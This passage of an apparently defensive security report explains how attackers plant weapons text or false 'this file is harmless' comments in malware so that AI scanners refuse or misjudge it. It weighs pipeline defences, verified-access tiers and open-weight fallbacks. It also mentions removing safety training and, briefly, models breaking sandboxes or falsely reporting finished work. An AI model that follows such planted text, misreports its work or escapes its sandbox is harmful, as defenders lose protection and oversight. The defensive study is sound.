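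An ordinary parser should remove the comments, because it can't refuse. It has to follow the language's syntax, since a simple search for comment markers can mistake part of a string for the start of a comment and delete working code. An attacker could exploit that error to hide code from the model.

Removing comments leaves many other triggers in place. Only one of the four alterations Rao and colleagues designed to cause refusals consisted purely of comments. Neutral names could replace the altered variable and function names, and a parser can delete some code that never runs, though Rao and colleagues hid their unused code behind a condition that looks as if it might be true. None of this would prevent refusals caused by the malware's own functions, which had a much stronger effect than weapons text in Guzmán Lorenzo's tests.

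Each removal also destroys evidence. Wu and Nita-Rotaru decided against removing all comments because earlier research had found that comments help models detect flaws. Some malicious scripts read their own source code and run instructions hidden in a comment, so removing comments could remove the attack itself. Text strings are even more valuable because they often contain the addresses that malware contacts and the commands it runs. A safer approach is to replace long strings with labelled placeholders and have ordinary software extract any addresses and commands.

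Summarising comments with a model is less attractive because the summariser would have to read the planted text, so it could refuse or repeat a false claim in its own words. A team that does summarise should use a separate request and treat the summary as untrusted too.

The removed text is useful for catching attackers. Fetterman traced one comment aimed at AI tools from a simple malware sample to nine other scripts by at least four actors, who had copied it word for word over 15 months. That comment asked the model to skip the file, claiming it was harmless, but the same kind of search would work for text known to trigger refusals. An exact search misses reworded or translated copies, so the team should also look for any text that addresses an AI system or has no plausible connection with the code.

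Cloudflare's results show that discarding obvious comments before this search would remove one of the strongest signs that a file is malicious. When deceptive comments made up more than 25% of a file, the models detected 99% of the malicious scripts, because the comments looked suspicious. When the comments made up less than 1%, detection fell to 53%, compared with 67% when no comments were added.

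### Requiring an explicit verdict

The scanner should accept a file as clean only if the model returns a valid verdict of "clean". It should treat anything else as unfinished, including an empty reply, a refusal in prose, an error, a timeout or a truncated answer. ESET similarly recommends that a lack of output trigger further checks, and that companies find out what their tools do when a model refuses or can't finish. These recommendations follow from how the attack works, but ESET doesn't report testing them. A team can use the stand-in model described earlier to check whether its own software follows them.

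The verdict format needs an option such as "could not assess". Many systems can force a model to choose from a fixed list of answers. If the only choices are "malicious" and "clean", a model that would otherwise refuse has to pick one, and the software may record a confident verdict that isn't based on any analysis.

In a study of seven models, Cloudflare recorded a separate "unknown" verdict whenever a model refused or broke the required format. Some of the strongest models returned garbled text or refusals after researchers added 1,000 or more comments to a script. Cloudflare warns that this can stop an automated system from blocking the script. At least one of its published comparisons of detection rates excludes malformed replies. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring a model's judgement, but it may overstate how much malware a real pipeline would stop.

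Sending files in batches can also leave some unexamined. If the software sends 50 files in one request and gets 49 verdicts back, it must be able to identify the missing one, so it should give each file a fingerprint and require a matching verdict. Sending files separately is safer, because one planted trigger could otherwise make the model refuse the whole batch.

The software should also record how much of each file the model received, because a "clean" verdict on the first half of a file doesn't cover the rest. Cloudflare's models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, partly because some files didn't fit in the models' context windows. Cloudflare recommends choosing which parts of a file to send and giving the working code priority over standard headers and library code.

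### Choosing what happens to a refused file

Even with these precautions, the model will refuse some files. The company in the example can let them through, block them or ask analysts to review them. If each review takes 15 minutes, 110 refusals a day take about 27.5 hours to review, which would occupy more than three analysts full time. The table assumes that the analysts make no mistakes.

| What happens to refused files | Malicious files let in | Harmless files blocked or delayed | Analyst time per day |
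|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 10 | 0 | None |
| Fail closed | 0 | About 100 blocked | None at first, then complaints |
| Hold until an analyst reviews | 0 | About 100 delayed | 27.5 hours |
| Release, then have an analyst review | 10 until someone finds them | 0 | 27.5 hours |

Failing open is hard to justify when the model is the only check, because an attacker who can cause a refusal gets in. It may be acceptable when other controls cover the same risk. For example, a company might let a refused document through if employees can open it only in an isolated viewer.

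Failing closed suits files that can wait, such as a routine update to a software library. It is a poor choice for messages to an emergency service, where a blocked message could do more harm than a missed attack. For cases in between, a team can hold files from unknown senders and release those from established senders while an analyst reviews them. Trusting established senders still carries some risk, since the Hades attackers hijacked real research tools.

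Escalation works only if people have time to review the files. If the company has one analyst with four hours a day for this, the analyst can review 16 of the 110 files. The team should deliberately choose a rule for how the software handles the other 94. Otherwise, files may leave the queue when a time limit expires, which amounts to failing open after a delay.

#### Retrying with a different request

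Automatically resending the same request can shrink the queue if some refusals were flukes, but it often fails because the model refuses the same file every time. Repeated refusals could also count against the team's account with the provider.

A better retry changes one thing, such as removing the comments from the refused file. If the model accepts that copy, the team gets an analysis and a strong hint that the trigger was in the comments. Retrying only the refused files adds about 110 requests a day in the example, whereas sending two versions of every file would add 10,000. If the shorter copies produced verdicts for 80 of the 110 files, analysts would need 7.5 hours for the remaining 30, instead of 27.5 hours for all 110. If the verdict on a shortened copy is clean, the conventional checks must still support it before the software releases the original.

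Changing the question may also help. Guzmán Lorenzo's results suggest that the model refused more often when the request mentioned security, so a retry could ask what the program does when it runs. Cloudflare recommends specific questions, such as whether a script is a phishing page, because they produce more accurate answers, but they may also make a refusal more likely. A team could ask for a plain description of the program first, then ask the specific question, and test whether this reduces refusals on its own files.

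### Using the refusal as evidence

Before the model reads a file, the chance that it is malicious is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. A refusal raises that chance considerably, because the model refuses half of the malicious files and only 1% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after observing its effect,

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{refused})=\frac{0.002\times0.5}{0.002\times0.5+0.998\times0.01}\approx 9.1\%.$$

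A refused file is therefore about 45 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random. A system that records refusals as "no findings" discards this information.

About 10 of every 11 refused files are harmless, so a refusal alone doesn't justify calling a file malicious. A refusal is a good reason to move the file up the queue and run slower checks, such as a longer sandbox test. Several weak signals can be convincing together, such as a refusal, a new publisher and an installation script that a simple library shouldn't need.

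A refusal is stronger evidence that a file is malicious when the model rarely refuses harmless files. If the model refused 5% of harmless files, the chance that a refused file was malicious would fall to about 2%. If it refused 0.1%, the chance would rise to about 50%. In the example, good conventional checks that first remove 12 of the 20 malicious files also lower the chance, to about 4%, because fewer malicious files are left to refuse. The queue hardly shrinks, though, because nearly all the files in it are harmless.

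#### When attackers plant triggers in harmless files

An attacker who knows that analysts review refused files can try to overwhelm the analysts. Suppose he submits 1,000 extra harmless files a day that contain triggers, and the model refuses half of them. It would then refuse about 610 files a day, ten of them malicious. The chance that a refused file is malicious would fall from 9.1% to 1.6%, and reviewing all the refused files would take about 152 hours a day. If the analysts could still review only 110 files a day and chose them at random, they would find about two of the ten malicious files.

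The flood does much less damage to a system that fails closed. Most of the extra files it blocks come from the attacker, and nobody at the company needs them. To cause serious disruption, the attacker has to get triggers into files that people want, perhaps by contributing a comment to a popular open-source library.

Software can separate much of the flood from ordinary refusals by searching for the planted text. It can group files that contain the same trigger, hold the whole group and send the text to an analyst for a single review. The analyst shouldn't release the group after finding one harmless file, because the attacker may have hidden the malware among the decoys. Apart from security research and test data, legitimate files rarely need text meant to stop an AI scanner, so holding these files should disrupt little legitimate work. If an attacker rewords every copy, grouping will be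 harder, and the team will need to limit how many files an unknown sender can submit.

### Asking a second model

ESET recommends that no single language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that companies should compare results from several models and other kinds of checks. The advice is sensible, but ESET does not report how much a second model helps, which depends on whether the two models refuse the same files.

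Suppose the company in the example sends its 110 refused files to a second model with the same refusal rates. If the two models' refusals are independent, the second model refuses one of the 100 harmless files and five of the ten malicious ones. If the same planted triggers work on both models, it refuses all ten malicious files.

| Relationship between the models | Harmless files both refuse | Malicious files both refuse | Chance that such a file is malicious | Time to review them |
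|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refusals | 1 | 5 | 83% | 1.5 hours |
| Same triggers work, other refusals independent | 1 | 10 | 91% | 2.7 hours |
| Both models refuse exactly the same files | 100 | 10 | 9% | 27.5 hours |

A second model can save analysts a lot of time even when the attacker's triggers work on both models. It clears nearly all the harmless files, and the files that both models refuse are probably malicious. But if the system lets files through after the second refusal, all ten malicious files get in, just as they would with one model. The system should therefore block any file that both models refuse or send it for review.

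Real pairs of models probably fall between these cases. A company that used Haiku 4.5 as a backup for Opus 4.6 would have gained nothing on Guzmán Lorenzo's file of malware-like functions, and Li and colleagues' documents often stopped models from several companies. Rao and colleagues' results vary more. CodeGemma never refused their altered programs, but Gemma 3, a later model from the same developer, often did, so the developer's name is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. A team should test each candidate backup on its own refused files and count how many the backup also refuses.

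If refused files go to a second model that is weaker, an attacker can trigger a refusal on purpose so that the file reaches the model that is easier to fool. The same file could contain both a refusal trigger for the stronger model and a false safety claim for the weaker one. The software should therefore attach the original refusal to the second model's verdict and require a clean sandbox run or another independent check before it releases the file. VulTrial's results also suggest that it is risky to let models argue until they agree. If one model finds something malicious, that finding should stand even if another model judges the file safe.

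### Agents that stop halfway

A refused file can wait in a queue, but an agent responding to a break-in may already have changed several systems when its model refuses, and the remaining work can't always wait.

Suppose the company assigns an agent to contain an intruder who has stolen an employee's password. The agent disconnects the employee's laptop and resets the password. It then reads the intruder's commands to find out which other systems are affected, and the model refuses to continue. The intruder may still have copied access keys and an open session that survives the password reset, and he now knows he has been detected. Stopping here could be worse than waiting an hour and carrying out the whole plan at once.

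No published work has tested the safeguards below against induced refusals. They are standard precautions for any automated process that can fail partway, applied here to a model that refuses.

The most useful precaution is to carry out urgent steps without the model. Once a person or the agent has decided to contain an account, an ordinary script can reset the password, end all open sessions and disable the access keys as one operation, so the model doesn't have to read any of the intruder's text between steps. The agent can investigate the commands after the account is contained.

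For longer tasks, the controlling software should save a checkpoint after each step, recording what the agent has done, what it has confirmed and what remains. It should write this record from the results of each action, because the model may refuse before it can summarise its work, or wrongly report that it has finished. Another model or a person can then continue from the last confirmed step. Each step should also be safe to repeat, so that disabling an account a second time, for example, causes no damage.

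The team also needs to decide in advance what state each system should stay in if the agent stops. A disconnected laptop can usually stay disconnected until a person checks it, and a suspected stolen key can stay disabled. But suddenly disconnecting a hospital's patient records or a factory's control system may endanger people, so the agent might instead restrict the affected account and call an engineer without shutting anything down. Deleting files and rebuilding machines should come last and require approval, because they can destroy evidence and are hard to reverse.

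Attackers can abuse these defaults too. If a refusal automatically disconnects a server, anyone who can plant text in that server's logs may be able to take it offline. An automatic disconnection should therefore require separate evidence of a break-in, such as an alert from the server's own security software.

Time limits deal with agents that stall without refusing. Zhou and colleagues' attack on guardrails made some agent systems wait up to 148 times as long as usual, so a two-second check could take about five minutes. The software should set a limit for each step and another for the whole task. When either limit expires, it should apply the chosen default, save the checkpoint and alert a named person. The limit for containment should be short, since the intruder can keep working while the agent waits. ESET has warned that attackers might also steer agents into actions that need human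 approval. If the only person who can approve an action is asleep, the attacker can keep working until morning, so the team needs a second contact and a default that takes effect if neither responds.

Agents also use tools such as unpackers, which extract the contents of compressed or disguised files. ESET warns that attackers could hijack some calls to these tools to deliver and run malware. The tools should therefore run in isolation from the systems the agent is protecting and have no access to the credentials it uses for containment.

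## Securing a model that will do the work

A team that handles refusals well loses no files, but it still has to analyse the refused ones some other way. It can reduce that work by using a model that refuses less. One option is verified access, in which a provider relaxes some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Another is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The team can run one on its own machines, rented machines or hardware shared with other organisations.

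### Verified access in late 2026

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals who wanted fewer refusals on security tasks. In August it created two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work.

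Anthropic offers one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers that also relax safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
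|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking and patching vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | None given |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
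| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Most people who analyse malware and logs need only Blue or Defense Access. For Blue, OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least weekly. Red Team Access requires more evidence, such as a security certificate or the testers' professional qualifications.

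#### What approval changes

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a supported model but not the refusals it learned in training, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced attack requests. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered only 57.3% of them, so special training doesn't guarantee compliance either. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse than the general model at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports.

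Blue doesn't reduce refusals on every model. In late November, OpenAI listed reduced refusals under Blue for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Blue users got reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models only if their organisation also had Red approval, and the GPT-6.2 models required Red itself. A team with Blue alone therefore has to choose between a newer model with ordinary safeguards and an older one that refuses less.

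Anthropic has published a test of its tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

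The Red Team result of 68% is close to the 67.6% that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Defense Access isn't supposed to permit attacks, so its 46 blocks aren't over-refusals. The test therefore can't be used to predict how often Defense Access will interrupt a malware analyst, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some permitted work refused.

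A team can also be approved and still see no change. Both companies require an administrator to switch on the relaxed safeguards for most business accounts, and OpenAI's newer models apply ordinary safeguards to any request that doesn't specify the relaxed ones. On Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access loses the relaxed safeguards in every workspace until it removes someone. A manager who adds colleagues during a break-in could exceed the limit and bring back the refusals that approval was meant to prevent.

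### Whether cyber permission covers planted weapons text

The decoys in Hades and GuardBreaker concern biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic states that its programme changes only the cyber safeguards, and that safeguards in other fields, such as biology research, still apply in every tier. A team in the highest tier could therefore be allowed to analyse a credential stealer and still get a refusal because of a decoy comment above the code.

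OpenAI says that other safeguards still apply after approval, but it doesn't name biology or weapons. Daybreak probably doesn't lift its safeguards on those topics either. Neither company reports testing a verified account on malware that contains weapons text, so a team would have to test this itself.

Anthropic also has a verification programme for life scientists, but it is unlikely to help a security team, which has no biology research to declare.

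Recent loosening of the biology safeguards may not help much either. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. Anthropic did this by allowing more harmless requests while still barring virology and toxicology. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cyber blocks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1. But an attacker who wants a refusal will write about something plainly prohibited, which the safeguards still have to catch.

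Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so the model that answers is a clue to why the request was blocked. If a malware scanner's log shows an answer from Opus 5, the team should search the file for planted text, because ordinary malware contains nothing that should trigger a biology safeguard.

For files like these, removing comments before the model reads them will probably do more good than a higher tier.

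### Stolen accounts, insiders and defenders left out

Verified accounts are attractive to thieves because whoever holds one can use a capable model with fewer restrictions. Replacing keys weekly limits the damage, but a key stolen at a random moment still works for three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time to plan an attack. Defense Access will stop allowing long-lived API keys on 15 December 2026, and a scanner that still depends on one will lose the relaxed safeguards that day. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead, in which software proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential.

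An insider can misuse the model without stealing a key. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. It also normally keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. A security team can also give each person the lowest tier that suits their work.

Relaxing a model's safeguards creates another risk. A scanning agent reads text written by attackers, and if they use that text to take control of it, the agent is less likely to refuse harmful instructions. OpenAI advises customers to isolate such agents from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to have a separate check on risky actions.

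Small organisations can apply for the basic tiers, but many defenders will still not get access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons for rejection. Anthropic may be unable to confirm the applicant's identity, or may worry that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. If so, an organisation's competitive position depends partly on a review it doesn't control.

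The rules are particularly awkward for security companies that protect other people's networks, and many small organisations rely on those companies. Daybreak access covers internal work only, although OpenAI has a separate programme for partners. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. By December it was accepting applications for services run by the security company's own staff and for products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not for products that let customers write their own prompts.

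Some defenders can get a model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finished item, such as a patch or an alert. One of these products, Claude Security, is available to Enterprise customers outside the verification programme. In October, Anthropic (2026) also launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of power, water and transport systems. These mostly address vulnerabilities in the defender's own code or equipment, and a code scanner would be little help to a small charity with a suspicious attachment.

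### Running an open-weight model

After hosted models blocked its investigation, Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Self-hosting removes the provider's filters and account reviews. It also protects defenders from losing access when a provider suspends a model. Before 1 July 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationalities quickly enough.

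#### Hardware, skill and confidentiality

Memory is usually the first obstacle. The parameters alone take up roughly

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

gigabytes, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one. At 4 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model needs 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. A 700-billion-parameter model needs 350, which takes several data-centre cards, and more than a terabyte at 16 bits. The text being analysed needs further memory. Storing parameters with fewer bits can make a model less accurate, so a team should test the compressed version it intends to run.

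Cisco Talos warns that buying suitable processors can take months and that running them takes specialists whom most security teams don't employ. A team can't get the processors or the specialists in the middle of a break-in. Under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for a small organisation. Another claimed that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop machines, but didn't report testing it.

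Self-hosting is hard to justify on price alone. Suppose a team has a log of 17,000 events averaging 300 tokens each, or 5.1 million tokens. At Mythos 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, processing the whole log costs about $41 once or $816 for 20 passes, before charges for the model's answers. Hardware that sits idle between incidents costs far more, so a team that self-hosts is paying for certainty that it can do the work.

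A team that runs its own model can also keep its data confidential, as Hugging Face did. Customers of a hosted model may have to let the provider retain their data to get verified access, although Anthropic allows some exemptions and plans a system in which eligible companies store the data themselves. A team that hosts its own model still has to secure it, because its logs will contain the same credentials.

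#### How much capability the team gives up

Cisco Talos argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap with hosted models, but it cites no measurements. Hosted models are still improving quickly. On the benchmark used to test Anthropic's tiers, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, up from its predecessor's 61.7%. No open-weight model was included, so the benchmark doesn't show how large the gap is.

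A general figure for the gap would be of limited use anyway, because a team needs to know how the models compare on its own cases. Let $a_h$ be the share of cases a hosted model gets right when it answers, $r$ its refusal rate, and $a_o$ the share that an open-weight model gets right, counting its refusals as failures. The open-weight model completes more of the work when

$$r > 1-\frac{a_o}{a_h}.$$

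If the hosted model is right 90% of the time and the open-weight model 80%, the break-even refusal rate is about 11%. At a refusal rate of 2%, the hosted model gets 88% of cases right and is the better choice. At 12.2%, the rate in the student competition, it gets 79% right and is slightly worse. On files with a trigger that always causes a refusal, it gets none right, so any open-weight model that can read them is an improvement.

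#### Open-weight models can refuse too

Downloading a model doesn't remove its safety training, as the refusals by Llama 3.3 and CodeLlama showed. Cisco Talos calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", but Hugging Face's disclosure shows only that the model completed its task, and doesn't describe it that way or give its refusal rate.

Owners can remove a model's safety training, a process called abliteration. Even if this ends refusals, a comment claiming that malicious code is safe could still mislead the model, and an attacker could refine such a comment on his own copy of the model. Abliteration also changes the model, so owners need to test its accuracy again.

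Hugging Face's fallback model was Chinese, and some organisations can't or won't use Chinese models. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that such models could contain backdoors, but notes that a US ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had blocked its work. Blocking the model's internet access would stop it from sending data out, but a backdoored model could still call certain malware clean, so conventional checks are still necessary. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Rohit Valia says organisations should test open models for changes in behaviour as well as flaws in their code. His company, Tumeryk, promotes trust scores for AI models and stands to benefit from this advice, but the advice is sound.

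### Renting, combining and sharing models

A team without hardware can have another company run its chosen model. Cisco Talos names Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry as platforms that can do this without adding their own refusals. The team avoids most of the maintenance, but the malware samples and logs it analyzes go to an outside company. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may come with the filters the team wanted to avoid. The contract should specify which filters apply and guarantee capacity during an incident.

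A team can also keep a hosted model for most work and send refused requests to an open-weight one. Based on the figures above and a 12.2% refusal rate, this combination would get about 89% of cases right, compared with 79% for the hosted model alone and 80% for the open-weight one. If the refused cases are harder and the second model gets only half of them right, the total falls to 85%. The arrangement guarantees a response, as Cisco Talos says it does, only if the second model never refuses. The two models may interpret the same prompt differently, so the team has to test its instructions on both.

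The most speculative option is for an industry to share a model. Many industries have groups that exchange threat intelligence, and Cisco Talos suggests that these groups could jointly pay for a model and govern its use, but it gives no example of a group that has built such a system. Members would have to agree on safety rules, and capacity could run short when they most need it. Suppose 30 hospitals share hardware that can support three investigations at once. If each hospital has an incident on 2% of days, and the incidents are independent, more than three hospitals will need the hardware on only about 0.3% of days. But if one piece of malware hits all 30 at once, 27 will have to wait.

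### Who should control the safeguards

Cisco Talos wants defenders to have the final say over what their AI may do, which it calls operational sovereignty. It argues that attackers face no "safety penalty", because they can pick an open-weight model that won't refuse them, while defenders who rely on hosted models lose time to every refusal. It also objects that a provider can break a security team's workflow by changing its policy or model without warning. Cisco Talos would still keep safeguards. A team could, for example, let its model explain any malware but forbid it to delete files without approval.

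Providers reply that a model that helps a defender find a weakness will also help an attacker exploit it. The test of Anthropic's tiers supports this, since Opus 5.5 completed none of the simulated operations with ordinary safeguards and 34 of 50 with Red Team Access. Removing the safeguards for everyone would give that ability to anyone with an account. Anthropic argues that people who can prompt a model directly pose the greatest risk, because they can try to steer it towards harm, so it prefers to give most customers finished results. Before Fable 5 was released, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that building cyber safeguards that are both strong and precise was "a major challenge".

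The disagreement depends largely on how good open-weight models are compared with hosted ones. If they are nearly as good, the safeguards on hosted models keep little from attackers, as Cisco Talos says, but defenders also lose little by switching, apart from the cost of hardware and expertise. If open-weight models are well behind, refusals hurt defenders more, but the safeguards also keep something valuable from attackers. Cisco Talos's case is therefore strongest for organisations that can't afford to run a good open-weight model but face attackers who can.

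Verified access is a reasonable compromise for defenders who qualify, but the provider still controls it. Anthropic, for example, can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A team that relies on verified access should also have a second model that doesn't need the same provider's approval.

### Choosing a route and testing it

The suggestions below follow from the costs and eligibility rules above. No study has compared these routes on the same incidents.

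| Organisation | Main route | Backup | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher or open-source maintainer | Defense Access or Daybreak Blue | Small open-weight model | No access to the attack-testing tiers |
| Small organisation with no security staff | Outside security company | That company's human analysts | Must ask the company how it handles refusals |
| Company with a modest security team | Defense Access or Daybreak Blue | Open-weight model on a rented platform | The newest models may keep ordinary safeguards |
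| Large company with its own machines | Verified access | Self-hosted open-weight model | Must maintain and test two systems |
| Power, water or transport operator | Defense Access, with Anthropic's infrastructure programme if accepted | Self-hosted model inside the isolated network | Needs scarce specialists |
| Security company serving customers | Approved managed service or product | Open-weight model on dedicated hardware | Each service needs its own approval |
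| Organisation that can't qualify or can't send data out | Self-hosted open-weight model | A second open-weight model from another developer | Highest upfront cost |

Whatever the route, the team should rehearse an investigation before it needs one:

1. Choose a past incident that analysts have already solved by hand. Include the raw log with the attacker's commands, a malware sample and a file with planted weapons text.
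2. Run the material through the account and software that the team would use in a real incident. Confirm that the relaxed safeguards are on and record which model answers.
3. Remove the weapons text and run that file again. If the model now completes the analysis, the team's cyber permission doesn't cover the trigger.
4. Switch off the hosted model and repeat the investigation with the backup. Count how many of the known findings it recovers.
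5. Have someone other than the usual specialist start the backup outside office hours, using only the written instructions.

The team should time the backup on a full-sized log. If a batch of 100 events takes two minutes, a log of 17,000 events takes 5 hours and 40 minutes one batch at a time, or 1 hour and 25 minutes with four batches running at once. The team can then decide whether to buy or reserve more capacity.

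It should repeat the rehearsal whenever a provider changes its models or access rules. OpenAI, for example, plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so any team still using it has to test a replacement before then.

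## Setting the refusal threshold when attackers can trigger it

A security team can choose its model and plan for refusals, but the developer decides how suspicious a request must look before the model or a classifier refuses it. Developers have mostly set this threshold to stop people who want help with harmful tasks. They now also have to consider attackers who try to get defenders' requests refused, because lowering the threshold to stop misuse can make those refusals easier to trigger.

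### The basic rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is an attempt at misuse. Refusing a defender costs $C_r$, helping an attacker costs $C_m$, and correct decisions cost nothing. A refusal then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_r$, and an answer has an expected cost of $pC_m$. Refusing is cheaper when $pC_m > (1-p)C_r$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r+C_m}.$$

If helping an attacker does 99 times as much harm as refusing a defender, the threshold is $1/(1+99)$, or 1%. The developer should then refuse a request that has a 2% chance of being misuse, even though 49 out of 50 such requests are honest. Some over-refusal is therefore rational, and Anthropic deliberately accepts it with its safety margin.

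The rule is standard in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) deals with decisions in which one kind of error is worse than the other. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a research group in Munich, add that the classifier's probability estimates must be trustworthy, but a planted trigger makes them untrustworthy.

### What the rule leaves out

Suppose one request in 1,000 is misuse, and the model should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being misuse. Text about a prohibited weapon appears in 5% of misuse requests and 0.1% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a request containing such text has a 4.8% chance of being misuse, so the model should refuse it. Attackers then plant the text in malware that defenders submit for analysis, until 2% of honest requests contain it. The chance of misuse falls to about 0.25%, so the model should now answer, but it still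 refuses because a classifier trained on the old traffic estimates 4.8%.

The developer can retrain the classifier on newer traffic. But if the classifier learns to ignore weapons text inside files, people who want weapons help can put their requests inside files, and the probability rises again. The probability depends on how both these people and the attackers who trigger refusals respond to the safeguard, so any estimate of it will soon be out of date.

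The two costs also change with the situation. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Situation | $C_r$ | $C_m$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security question | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The defender is dealing with a live break-in | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| Attackers can get most of the same help elsewhere | 1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Both of the above | 20 | 9.9 | 67% |
| Help with a weapon that could kill thousands | 1 | 999,999 | 0.0001% |

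A provider usually can't tell whether a defender is dealing with a break-in, because anyone can claim to be. It also can't see what the customer's software does after a refusal. If the software records the file it was checking as clean, $C_r$ includes the damage the malware then does.

$C_m$ should include only the extra harm that the model's answer makes possible, so it is lower when an attacker could get the same answer from an open-weight model. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It contains 430 tasks built from known software flaws and security puzzles. Each task has three parts: explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and writing a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much of an attacker's work it would do.

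To check the ratings, the researchers asked two open-weight models to write exploits, with and without a finished proof of concept. The table shows how many exploits worked.

| Rating of the proof of concept | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without | DeepSeek, with | MiMo V2.6 Pro, without | MiMo, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

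Both models often succeeded without help, so refusals by hosted models withhold less from attackers than they would if open-weight models didn't exist. But $C_m$ still isn't zero, because an attacker could get a highly rated proof of concept from a stronger hosted model and finish the exploit with an open-weight one. The increase at rating 4 is unsurprising, because those proofs of concept are already nearly complete exploits. Proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 made much less difference, so a developer can probably allow them at little risk, although only 25 tasks had those ratings.

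### Why weapons text is an attractive trigger

At a threshold of 0.0001%, the developer should refuse any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being misuse. No classifier can estimate probabilities that finely, so in practice a safeguard this strict blocks nearly everything that looks like a request for the prohibited help. An attacker who plants such a request therefore needs to create only a slight suspicion that the analyst is dangerous.

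The strictness also causes a provider few problems in ordinary use, because few customers ask about these weapons. Security teams had no reason to send text about them until attackers began adding it to malware, so a developer looking at past traffic would have seen almost no harm from a very low threshold.

The high value of $C_m$ applies to answers that help someone build a weapon. A report that a file steals passwords and includes a decoy gives no such help, whatever request the decoy contains, so $C_m$ is close to zero and the rule favours answering. A model makes an error when it applies the weapons threshold based on what the file contains instead of what its answer would reveal.

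### How well safeguards separate the two groups

A refusal threshold works only as well as the model or classifier behind it. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models, counting explanations and proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe and everything else as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28 to 62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models complied with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they succeeded on 59 to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

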